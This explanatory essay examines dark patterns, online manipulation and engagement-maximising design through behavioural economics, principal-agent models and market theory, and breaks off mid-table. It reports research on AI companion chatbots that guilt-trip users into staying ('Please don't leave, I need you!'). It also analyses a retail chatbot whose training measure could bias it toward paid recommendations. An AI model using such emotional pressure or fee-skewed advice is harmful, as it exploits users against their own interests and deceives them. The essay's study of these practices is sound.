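# Persuasive AI and Consumer Manipulation: How Incentives Shape Dark Patterns and Engagement-Maximising Products

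## What dark patterns, manipulation and engagement maximisation are

A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is a feature of a website or app that steers users into choices they would not make if it presented their options plainly. Examples include a fee that appears only on the last page of a purchase and a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to end. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by figures such as minutes, clicks, messages or return visits. Engagement maximisation means choosing designs or content because they raise those figures. The two practices overlap because a firm that earns money from time on screen gains from a design that makes leaving harder. But a firm can also raise engagement without dark patterns, for example by adding better novels to a reading app.

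Shopkeepers and advertisers have always tried to influence customers, and people have long argued about when selling turns into manipulation. Online, a firm can change a page for millions of people at once and measure within weeks how that affects their behaviour.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to evaluate. Coercion, such as a threat, leaves a person with only one sensible option. People usually know when either is being used on them. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person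 decides, without the person noticing or easily being able to find out. Manipulation can involve lying, but it can also play on a fear or a habit of thought without stating anything false.

An advertisement for a vacuum cleaner that gives the true price, weight and noise level is a fair form of persuasion, because the reader knows it is an advertisement and can compare the figures with a rival's. Even such an advertisement may be unfair, since a seller can mislead by choosing which true facts to print, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes. Most philosophical complaints about advertising concern advertisements that carry no information.

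The shopping site JustFab showed a countdown timer beside an offer that stayed valid after the time ran out (Narayanan et al., 2020, *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future*). The timer misled shoppers about the deadline, and they could find out only by letting the time expire. If the offer had ended at zero, the timer would have given shoppers relevant information, though it would still have hurried them.

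An AI companion is a chatbot that a firm markets as a friend, partner or confidant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected the replies that popular companion apps gave when users said goodbye, including "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Such pleas are hard to classify because the user can easily see what they are for. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation, and they hold that, strictly speaking, it manipulates only people who don't notice the strategy. That is hard to accept, because people often call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, and all of these are difficult to miss.

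Two rival accounts explain the chatbot better. One treats manipulation as trickery, which includes inducing an emotion that does not fit the situation. Guilt at leaving a chatbot seems to be such an emotion, because the software has no evident stake in whether the user stays. The other account treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, and the chatbot's plea does make leaving emotionally harder. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition doesn't explain what these two methods have in common, but it does sort the practical cases, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is good enough for regulation. Manipulation, then, is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's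 judgement or by hiding what the influencer is doing, rather than by giving reasons. The false timer does both, and the lonely chatbot exploits a weakness.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must therefore show it by experiment.

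### The term "dark pattern" and the main types

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the term "dark patterns" in a blog post, *Dark Patterns*, on 8 July 2010. Designers already used "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or error. Brignull wanted a term for bad design carefully crafted, with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick people. His examples included low-cost airlines that add insurance to the basket without being asked and mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He excluded plain scams because he was targeting otherwise respectable products.

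Brignull later wrote in *Part 3: Types of deceptive pattern* that the names he coined were "more of a rallying cry to action" than a rigorous classification. Others have since produced many classifications. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, counted 262 entries across eleven lists from academics, regulators and Brignull, and merged them into 64 types. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, found a simpler division between designs that alter the information users receive and those that alter their choices.

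Hidden costs, false scarcity and forced continuity work mainly by withholding or distorting information. Hidden costs are charges, such as delivery fees, that appear only when the buyer is about to pay and is unlikely to turn back. False scarcity means invented deadlines or shortages. Forced continuity is a free trial that rolls over into a paid subscription without clear notice. Definitions vary. For example, NT Consumer Affairs' *Dark patterns*, a guide from Australia's Northern Territory, uses "forced continuity" for any subscription that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

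Other designs bias the choice without misstating the facts. The clearest example is making it hard to cancel, as when a customer can sign up online in two clicks but has to telephone or post a letter to leave. Preselected options make the seller's preferred answer the default. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, describe the page that Best Buy, an American electronics retailer, showed in July 2019 to people who had clicked "unsubscribe". The box for receiving all marketing emails was already ticked, so anyone who just pressed "submit" stayed on the list. Confirm-shaming words the refusal so that choosing it feels embarrassing, as in "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price".

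Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar point out that definitions based on trickery don't cover every dark pattern. Confirm-shaming buttons and compulsory phone calls, for example, conceal nothing. Luguri and Strahilevitz offer a better test by contrasting dark patterns with ordinary marketing. Marketing is meant to change what people want, whereas most dark patterns get people to act against what they already want.

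### The weaknesses these designs exploit

Traditional economics assumes that buyers take in all the information in front of them and choose what suits them best. Behavioural economics assumes that people have limited time and brainpower, so they rely on rules of thumb that fail in predictable ways. *Bits of advice*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, links several of these failings to particular designs. Countdown timers, for instance, use people's tendency to value things more when they seem scarce.

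The default effect is people's tendency to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing. Countries that presume consent to organ donation have much higher consent rates than countries that require people to opt in. Preselected boxes and automatic renewals rely on the same tendency.

Inattention matters most for prices. A buyer who compares only headline figures will choose a ticket at 40 with a booking fee of 15 over a ticket at 50 with no fee, and will pay 5 more as a result. Economists call the fee a shrouded attribute, meaning a cost or feature that the seller could make plain but leaves hard to notice. Buyers can look harder, but Lechevalier (2024) observes in *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* that obscure terms increase the time and effort needed to find, understand and compare offers.

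Present bias is the tendency to give immediate benefits and burdens more weight than one's own earlier or later judgement would endorse. Suppose a woman pays 10 a month for a service she no longer wants, and cancelling requires a phone call that she would pay 12 to avoid. Suppose also that she counts anything in the future at half its value. Calling today costs her 12. Calling next month, after one more fee, will cost 22, which feels like 11 today, so she puts it off. Next month she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. If cancelling took one click, which she would pay only 2 to avoid, waiting a month would feel like a cost of 6, and she would cancel at once. Obstruction can therefore keep customers subscribed without making it impossible to leave, as long as the hassle exceeds a threshold, which is 10 in this example.

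How much she loses depends on how well she knows herself. If she is naive, meaning that she does not foresee hidden charges or her own lapses, she believes every month that she will make the call next month, and she may go on paying for years. If she is sophisticated, she foresees both. She knows that she would make the same excuse next month, and that a two-month delay would feel like a loss of 16, which is worse than making the call now. She therefore delays for one month at most, or never takes the free trial.

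### Why clicks and minutes are weak evidence of welfare

Consumer welfare is how well off people are by their own considered standards. Economists often infer it from choices, assuming that people want what they buy. This inference is sound when buyers saw the relevant facts, could easily have chosen otherwise and would stand by the decision later. Inattention, defaults and present bias each undermine one of these conditions. A customer who keeps paying because she hasn't got round to phoning to cancel looks the same in the firm's data as a loyal one.

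Time spent on a product is in one respect a worse guide than purchases to how well it serves the user, because time is also something the user gives up. A map that shows the way in ten seconds serves a driver better than one that takes a minute. But firms have reason to want users to stay longer. Narayanan and colleagues note that people who spend more time on an app buy more, give up more personal data and see more advertisements. Economists call this kind of conflict between a firm's earnings and its users' interests a principal-agent problem.

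Pressure on users who try to leave predates companion chatbots. Uber's app has shown drivers who tried to log off the message "Are you sure you want to go offline?" along with word of high demand nearby, a case Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) discuss in *Online Manipulation*. De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such pressure from a chatbot. In their experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 42 seconds for those told "I exist solely for you" and 98 seconds for those given a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say.

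Both replies are improvements if success is measured in minutes, but enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Curiosity explained it after the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in 75.4% of them the participant restated the wish to leave. The setting was artificial, since participants were paid and a pop-up told them when to say goodbye. The results are still good evidence that minutes can rise while people are trying to leave.

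### How an A/B test can select a dark pattern

An A/B test is a live experiment in which a firm randomly shows users different versions of a product and keeps the one that does best on a chosen metric. A grocer would have to rebuild the shelves to run one, as Oxera remarks, while a website can do it for almost nothing, and large services run dozens at once. The method suits dark patterns because psychology may suggest that urgency sells, but a firm needs a trial to find out how long a fake countdown should run. Narayanan and colleagues add that a team fixated on test results can arrive at a dark pattern "even if that is not the intent".

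A hypothetical film service charges 10 a month. While tidying the account page, a designer moves the cancel button into a sub-menu. The firm shows the old page to 10,000 subscribers and the new page to another 10,000, then compares monthly retention, the share still paying a month later. With the old page, 9,000 subscribers stay, compared with 9,300 with the new one. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the firm gives everyone the new page.

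Revenue per subscriber depends on retention. If a share *r* of subscribers stays each month, a new customer pays for the first month with certainty, the second with probability *r*, the third with probability *r*², and so on. The average customer therefore pays for 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) months. At a price of 10 per month, 90% retention gives an average lifetime of 10 months and revenue of 100 per customer, while 93% retention gives 14.3 months and revenue of 143.

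The films have not changed, so the average customer would have cancelled 4.3 months earlier under the old page. If the extra months are worth nothing to her, she loses the 43 that the firm gains, plus the time she spent hunting for the cancel button. If she still watches something now and then, she loses less. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because retention includes both subscribers who are happy to stay and those who are struggling to cancel.

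Of the 19 definitions of dark patterns that Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar compared, eight require intent on the designer's part, which makes them hard to apply when nobody meant any harm. Luguri and Strahilevitz likewise write of designers who "knowingly" confuse users. Gray and colleagues drop the requirement, which seems right for products that firms build by experiment, because an obscure button is just as hard to find whatever the designer intended. The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a similar view of manipulation itself. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a manipulator may simply be negligent, using a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to people. A firm that releases whichever version performs best in tests fits that description, and fits it better the more such tests it runs.

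Narayanan and colleagues advise designers to check quick metrics such as clicks against a slower one, and they suggest retention. This would catch a shrunken "Sponsored" label that wins clicks but gradually drives users away. But hiding the cancel button raises retention, so the check would miss it. To measure the effect on customers, the film service would have to count something else, such as the months people paid for without watching a film.

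## Principal-agent theory: what happens when sellers are paid for sales or screen time

The film service judged its cancel page by retention because it measured retention but not how much subscribers valued their extra months. Such gaps in measurement matter in any principal-agent problem, where an agent with its own aims acts for a principal who cannot see everything the agent does. A shop assistant is the shop's agent. When a customer asks her which vacuum cleaner to buy, she is in effect the customer's agent too, but only the shop pays her.

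### Paying for one task out of two

The simplest models give the agent a single task and predict how hard she will work at it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave her several tasks, some of which the principal cannot measure. Pay then affects how she divides her attention as well as how hard she works. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

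Suppose a saleswoman puts effort *t*₁ into closing sales and effort *t*₂ into the customer's benefit, for instance by finding out what he needs and telling him when a cheaper model will do. The firm pays her β per unit of *t*₁. It cannot measure *t*₂ and pays nothing for it, but she cares about her customers and values each unit at *b*. Her effort costs her ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + *k·t*₁*t*₂. The squared terms mean that each extra unit is more tiring than the last, and *k* measures how far work on one task makes the other harder. At her best choice, one more unit of either task brings her exactly what it costs:

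β = *t*₁ + *k·t*₂ and *b* = *t*₂ + *k·t*₁

Solving the two equations gives *t*₂ = (*b* − *k*β)/(1 − *k*²) and *t*₁ = (β − *kb*)/(1 − *k*²).

Let *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the seller puts 1 unit into the customer's benefit and none into selling. At β = 1, she puts 0.67 into each. At β = 2, she puts 2 into selling and none into the customer's benefit. She cares about customers equally in all three cases, and nobody has told her to neglect them. The same arithmetic applies to a product team if *t*₁ is work that adds minutes of use.

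The firm chooses β. Suppose each unit of selling effort earns it 2, and each unit of care for the customer earns it *m* through repeat business. If there is no risk to share and the firm can adjust the seller's base salary to divide the gains, its best choice is β = 2 − *km*. When good advice brings the firm nothing, *m* is 0, so β is 2 and the customer gets no attention. When *m* is 2, the firm lowers β to 1. The firm cannot reward the unmeasured task, so it can protect that task through pay only by paying less for the measured one. It will do so only to the extent that the customer's benefit comes back as revenue.

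All this assumes that *k* is positive. Learning the catalogue may help a saleswoman both to sell and to advise, in which case *k* is negative and a higher commission improves her advice. At the other extreme, an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee can then be the best contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure. If the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, the homeowner does best to offer none, even for finishing on time.

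Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Unlike a franchisee, a manager on the same terms would not bear the loss if she ruined the restaurant's reputation to increase this month's sales, so the company has reason to keep her incentives weak.

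### Why a firm tolerates bad advice

Sales pay can lead to bad advice as well as neglect. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models an agent who must find a customer and then advise him whether the product suits him. The firm sees only whether she made a sale, so it can't distinguish an agent who was idle from one who found a customer and honestly told him not to buy. If the firm penalises her for making no sale in order to discourage idleness, it also penalises honest advice.

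In the model, the firm pays a salary, adds a commission for a sale, and withholds both if evidence emerges that the product was unsuitable. Suppose the salary is 90 and one unsuitable sale in five leads to a proven complaint. With a commission of 10, the agent recommends the product to anyone it has at least a 50% chance of suiting. At 50%, she has a 90% chance of keeping the combined 100, which is worth the same to her as the certain 90 she would get by advising against it. If the commission rises to 15, the threshold falls to 29%, and above 22.5 she recommends the product to everybody.

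The firm could restore the old standard by raising the salary too, but it would then pay more to agents who may have done nothing. It settles for a lower standard and loses money on the least suitable sales, once it counts the expected penalties, because preventing those sales would cost even more in wages. The standard rises with the penalty for misselling, which includes lost reputation, and with the chance of detecting a bad sale. It falls when customers become harder to find, because the firm must then offer stronger sales incentives. Customers who expect to receive compensation will pay a higher price, which makes each sale more tempting. Inderst and Ottaviani show that a larger penalty still improves advice on balance, even if all of it goes to the customer.

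All of this holds even though the model's customers correctly foresee how good the advice will be and pay less when they expect it to be bad. The firm would therefore gain if it could bind itself to pay penalties, although the standard it chose would still be too low for society as a whole. The problem is worse when customers are naive. *How (not) to Pay for Advice* (2009), by the same two economists, argues that paying advisers through commissions can let sellers take the greatest possible advantage of customers who don't see the conflict of interest. But it finds that sellers also use commissions when customers are wary, even though the advice is then biased.

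### A field test with life insurance agents in India

For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained shoppers to life insurance agents in India. The agents mainly sold term insurance, which pays out only if the buyer dies within a fixed period, and whole-life insurance, which combines cover with savings. The paper compares policies from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation for a 35-year-old man seeking 500,000 rupees of cover. The whole-life policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years and would be worth about 878,000 rupees after 25 years. A term policy with the same nominal cover cost 2,767 rupees a year. A buyer who chose the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8% would have about 1,322,000 rupees after the same 25 years, about 50% more.

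Agents had a financial incentive to sell the worse product. Under one bank's arrangement with an insurer, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on whole-life plans and 25% on term plans. At those rates and the premiums above, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the savings-linked policy and 700 on the term policy.

In the main experiment, shoppers made 557 visits to 304 agents. The researchers randomly varied whether the shopper asked for affordable cover, which called for term insurance, or said he wanted to save but lacked discipline, which might justify whole life. They separately varied which product he said he had heard was good. When the shopper needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended only term and 74% recommended only whole life. Needing term insurance raised the share of recommendations that included any term policy by about 12 percentage points. Saying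 he had heard that term was good raised it by about 10, so agents responded to customers' beliefs almost as much as to their needs.

The sums that agents proposed fit the multitask model well. For shoppers who wanted cheap cover and had heard good things about term insurance, agents who offered a term policy proposed about 2.3 million rupees of cover at an annual premium of 31,000 rupees. Agents who offered whole life proposed 522,000 rupees of cover at an annual premium of 28,000. The premiums, on which commission depends, were similar, but the term policies provided about four times as much cover.

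From July 2010, a new regulation required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, a form of whole-life insurance that invests in shares. In 257 visits before and after the change, the share of agents recommending a unit-linked policy fell from 83% to 56%. Ordinary whole-life recommendations rose from 15% to 43%, while term insurance stayed at about 1%. Agents apparently switched to a product whose commission they did not have to disclose. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, and more of the later visits were to agents of the state insurer, who recommended fewer unit-linked policies anyway. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the estimated fall from 27 to 19 percentage points.

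The study is strong evidence that agents on commission gave bad advice, but weaker evidence that commission was the cause, because it had no comparison group of salaried agents. Some agents may not have known that term insurance was better. The published version of *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017) attributes the poor advice to both commissions and limited product knowledge.

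In *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, Barwick, Pathak and Wong examined 653,475 home listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes listed at lower commission rates were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. They attribute this to buyers' agents steering clients away from those homes. The rates were not randomly assigned, but the study could compare what happened when agents stood to earn more or less.

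### When users want two things at once

An insurance agent can mislead a customer because she knows more than he does, but a video feed can work against a user's interests even when he knows what it contains. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person with an impulsive self and a reflective self, and measure her welfare by what the reflective self wants. They compare her to a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps and wishes the host would take it away, but the host sees the empty bowl and refills it.

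In the model she views one item after another. As long as she is still interested, each item is worth *v* on average to her reflective self. The time it takes is worth *W* to her elsewhere. After each item she remains interested with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self may still carry on, and it does so with probability *p* at each item. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness". On average she views 1/(1 − *q*) items while interested and another *p*/(1 − *p*) after that, so that:

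length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and the platform can change only *p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
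| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves her with a net benefit of zero, exactly what she would have without the app.

Better prediction would not help the platform avoid this. Suppose it improves its content instead of making it more moreish, so that *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to about 0.93. Her visits again grow to 14 items, but her net benefit is 7, compared with 1 when moreishness caused the growth. Even a platform that could perfectly forecast the length of every visit would not know from this which of the two changes it had made.

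The platform in this model tries to make users happy but fails because it treats engagement as a sign of happiness. A firm that earns advertising money on every item viewed would choose the same level of moreishness deliberately. Both need a better measure of what users want, but the advertising-funded firm also needs an incentive to use it.

Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping content may also be better. If *v* rises by 0.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the user's net benefit rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, where her benefit is again zero.

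Zero is the lowest payoff only for a user who can foresee how much a visit will be worth to her. If she underestimates *p*, she may keep opening the app when *p* is actually 0.9. She will then view 19 items a visit and end up 4 worse off each time. Field experiments could measure how many real users misjudge themselves this way.

### A chatbot that serves a user, an operator and an advertiser

The Indian insurance agents each sold for one company. An independent adviser may take money from several. Economists call this common agency, in which several principals try to influence one agent. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) adapts the idea to an adviser who knows better than her customer which of two products suits him. Both producers pay her commissions, but she also cares whether he gets the right product, because of conscience, legal liability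 or her reputation.

Suppose a suitable choice is worth 100 more to an adviser than an unsuitable one, and product A pays her 20 more commission than product B. She recommends A whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being the better match, rather than the unbiased 50%. If suitability is worth only 25 to her, the threshold drops to 10%. When the two producers have equal costs, they end up offering equal commissions and her advice is unbiased. When one producer has lower costs, commissions can help by moving customers towards the product that is cheaper to supply. Compulsory disclosure reduces commissions, but it reduces the cheaper producer's more, so it can do harm when advisers already care a lot about suitability.

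A retailer might put a chatbot on its website and take a fee from a shoe manufacturer for each sale. A runner who asks the chatbot for advice wants shoes that fit, the retailer wants its margin, and the manufacturer wants its own shoe at the top of the list. The chatbot earns no commission, but the measure the retailer uses to instruct, select or train it plays the same role. If that measure adds the manufacturer's fee to the estimated quality of the match, the chatbot's recommendations will be biased in exactly the same way as those of an adviser who counts a commission the same way.

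How much each party pays matters less here than whether the payment depends on the recommendation. Suppose the runner pays 20 a month for a shopping assistant and the manufacturer pays 1 per sale. She pays more, but her payment stays the same whichever shoe the assistant recommends. She can influence the recommendation only by threatening to cancel over bad advice, which she can do only if she notices that the advice was bad.

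A human salesperson brings her own concern for customers to the job (the *b* of the multitask model), whereas a chatbot has only as much as its developer has built in and its operator has left in place. Chatbot sales are much easier to monitor than conversations in a shop, because the operator can store every conversation and have outsiders check a random sample for suitability. Better monitoring raises the standard of advice in *Misselling through Agents*, but an operator that loses nothing from a bad sale has no reason to check.

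### Agents of agents

The operator is also made up of several groups. Investors appoint managers, managers set targets for product teams, and the teams choose and adjust the model that talks to customers. Each group judges the next by something it can measure, such as revenue, monthly users or retention. If investors care about the company's reputation in ten years, and each layer passes on half of the concern it receives, an eighth of that concern is left after three layers.

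In Inderst and Ottaviani's first model, an owner who does her own selling sets a strictly higher standard of advice than a firm that employs an agent to sell, because the firm must also pay its agent for restraint. They cite Thomas Hubbard's study of vehicle inspections, which found that customers were less likely to get a favourable result at chain stores than at independent garages.

A product team resembles the manager of a company-owned fast-food restaurant, since both look after a reputation that belongs to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that the company should be wary of rewarding the team strongly for screen time or sales. The company can also restrict what the team may do, for example by forbidding it to test versions of the cancel page that add steps. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe such restrictions as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard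 to measure.

### When reputation disciplines sellers

Opponents of bans on commission argue that sellers who give bad advice will lose their customers. Suppose a bad recommendation gains the seller an amount *g*, and the customer discovers it with probability *d*. If he does, the seller loses future business worth *F* from him and any friends he warns. The risk of losing customers makes honest advice more profitable only when *dF* is greater than *g*.

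A café that serves stale cake saves perhaps 2 on a slice. Almost every customer notices, and a regular may be worth hundreds, so the café has good reason to serve fresh cake. The insurance agent has less reason to be honest. On the figures above, she gains about 8,100 rupees by selling the savings-linked policy. If one customer in twenty ever realises it was a bad buy, each of those customers would have to be worth more than 160,000 rupees in future commission for honesty to pay. Most will never realise, because the policy does pay something in the end, and by then she may have changed jobs.

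Anagol and colleagues found some evidence that agents gave better advice when the customer seemed able to go elsewhere. Among shoppers who needed term insurance but favoured whole life, 19% got a recommendation that included term if they mentioned having spoken to another agent, compared with 9% if they mentioned a friend. Most shoppers in both groups got no such recommendation.

Repeat custom is an even weaker check on engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user keeps coming back unless her visits leave her worse off than she would be without the platform. The risk of losing her therefore stops the platform from harming her overall, but gives it no reason to make her better off. If she also misjudges her own behaviour, the risk does not even prevent the harm.

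### What the models can establish

In these models, harm can arise even when a saleswoman cares about her customers, when buyers correctly foresee bad advice, or when a platform wants its users to be happy. A company's good intentions are therefore poor evidence that its product serves people well. But the theory doesn't give the value of *k* for a real sales team or of *p* for a real feed, and if *k* is negative, the multitask model implies that commissions should be higher.

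Different models can also explain the same facts. In Anagol and colleagues' model, insurers use high commissions to sell an inferior policy to people whom agents can persuade. They acknowledge that theories of shrouded attributes may also explain why the policy survives, and that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their experiment. To isolate the effect of pay, a researcher would have to randomly assign agents to commission or salary, then measure how well their customers fared.

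## Market theory: when competition makes manipulation worse

Customers can't punish a seller for a bad deal they never discover, but a rival would seem to have good reason to tell them about it. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could win customers from firms with expensive refills or repairs by charging less for its own and advertising the lower total cost. If he was right, hidden charges should last only where competition is weak.

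### Why rivals don't expose hidden fees

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) identifies a flaw in this argument. In its example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests compare only room prices, but once they arrive they spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing to provide. Competition for guests pushes the room price down to $80, so Hilton takes in $100 and breaks even. A rival called Transparent then advertises that Hilton's extras are expensive and Transparent's are free. With no income from extras, Transparent has to charge $100 for a room.

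A guest who sees the advertisement learns to bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, a nuisance she would pay $10 to avoid. Hilton now costs her $90 in all, compared with $100 at Transparent, so she stays at Hilton. As a result of the advertisement, Hilton loses $20, the guest saves $10 and Transparent gains nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching a customer to avoid a trap makes her less profitable to every firm, including the one that taught her.

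The argument works only if enough guests are naive. Suppose a share *α* of guests buy the extras at a price *p*, and the others take trouble worth *e* to avoid them. Competition lowers the room price to 100 − *αp*, so a sophisticated guest bears a total cost of 100 − *αp* + *e*. She prefers Hilton to Transparent as long as:

*α* > *e*/*p*

With the figures above, the threshold is reached when half of guests are naive. If three-quarters are naive, the room costs $85. A naive guest then pays $105 in all, while a sophisticated one bears $95, including the trouble of avoiding the extras. If only 40% are naive, the room costs $92 and a sophisticated guest bears $102, so Transparent can win her over. Below the threshold, hotels do better by publishing the price of extras and cutting it to $10, and then nobody bothers to avoid them.

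Competition works in one sense, since hotels do not raise their profits by hiding the price of extras, because they return the hidden revenue through cheaper rooms. But naive guests pay for the discount that sophisticated guests get, and the effort sophisticated guests make to avoid the extras is a waste for society as a whole.

If all customers were wary, they would assume that any price a firm hid was high, so firms with reasonable prices would publish them. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. Some facts are hard to communicate, so this ignorance doesn't prove that firms hide the cost. But on Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

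Customers do learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite research showing that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account. They expect each fee to become better known and lower over time, while new customers arrive and firms invent new fees.

### Why inferior products can be the most profitable

Hotels can return revenue from hidden charges to customers by lowering room prices. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) examines what happens when the advertised price cannot fall far enough to do this. American law, for example, prevents mutual funds from offering discounts to new investors, so their entry charge can't go below zero however much they later earn in management fees. A bank that paid people to take its credit card would attract people who never used it, and a free app that paid people to sign up would have much the same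 problem.

Suppose a subscription costs a firm 10 to supply and is worth 15 to customers. Firms have already cut the advertised price to its floor of zero, but customers later pay a hidden fee of 30 that they cannot avoid, so each customer brings in a profit of 20. If three equal firms share the market, each earns 6.7 per customer in the market. One firm could reveal every firm's fees, charge a price with no hidden fee and take all the customers. But it could charge at most 15 and earn 5 per customer, which is less than 6.7, so it keeps the fees hidden. With five firms, each earns only 4 from deception, so one of them will reveal the fees, and more competition protects customers in this case.

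Now suppose the subscription is worth only 8 to consumers. Anyone who knows the full price will pay at most 8, which doesn't cover the cost of 10, so no firm can gain by revealing the fees, however many firms there are. Deception is therefore most secure when a product is worth less to consumers than it costs to provide.

The same reasoning applies to a product that is worth making but is worse than an alternative. Investors who learn about the fees on an expensive, actively managed fund will move to a cheap index fund, which tracks the market. Competition has already removed most of the profit from index funds, so the firm that informed them gains little. Sophisticated investors have already bought index funds, so they don't put pressure on the expensive funds to cut their fees. A firm with a large enough cost advantage in the better product would gain from educating the public, but competition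 in that product removes this advantage.

Because the inferior product is the profitable one, firms also have reason to pay intermediaries to recommend it. This is consistent with the case of the Indian insurance agents, who earned far more for selling the worse policy.

Heidhues and colleagues infer from their model that if a hidden charge survives in a market with many firms, the product is probably inferior. This inference depends on their assumption that a single firm can inform every customer at no cost. They chose that assumption to show that firms may fail to educate customers even when education is easy. But informing customers is usually expensive, and they acknowledge that deception is then more likely to survive. A hidden fee in a crowded market is therefore weaker evidence of an inferior product than their basic model implies.

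### Competing for limited attention

Many online services are free and compete for people's time. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) assumes that each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. One of its examples is WhatsApp's double ticks, which show a sender that a message has arrived or been read. The ticks may pressure people to reply, which makes the app less pleasant to have but harder to ignore.

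In the model, a user who gives attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d* gets utility *u*(*a*, *d*). More attention brings more utility, though each extra minute adds less than the one before. A higher *d* reduces *u* at every level of attention, so the platform is less worth joining. It also raises the value of one more minute, so a user who has joined stays longer.

Platforms first choose *d*, and the user observes their choices. She then decides which platforms to join, and may join several. Finally, she divides up to *A* units of attention among them and incurs disutility from the total time she spends. Each platform's revenue equals *a*, the attention it receives, as if it sold advertising by the minute.

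A platform with no rival seeks as much of the user's attention as it can get without driving her away. If her attention budget, *A*, is so small that she would spend all of it on a service with no addictive features, the platform gains nothing by adding them. If *A* is larger, the platform adds addictive features until she either has no attention left to give or no longer gains from joining. In the latter case her net benefit is zero, as it is for the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when the platform keeps making her feed more moreish.

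A second platform changes both cases. When *A* is tight, the platforms can't increase the total time she spends, but each can take time from the other by being slightly more addictive. Economists call this business stealing. Both platforms do it, so they still split her time equally, but both services are now worse. When *A* is slack, the second platform helps her because she can drop one service and still have the other. Each platform therefore has to limit how addictive it is, so that it remains worth adding.

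Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with *u*(*a*, *d*) = 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)) and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of attention. Solving that example for two values of *A* gives the following results.

| Attention available (*A*) | Platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
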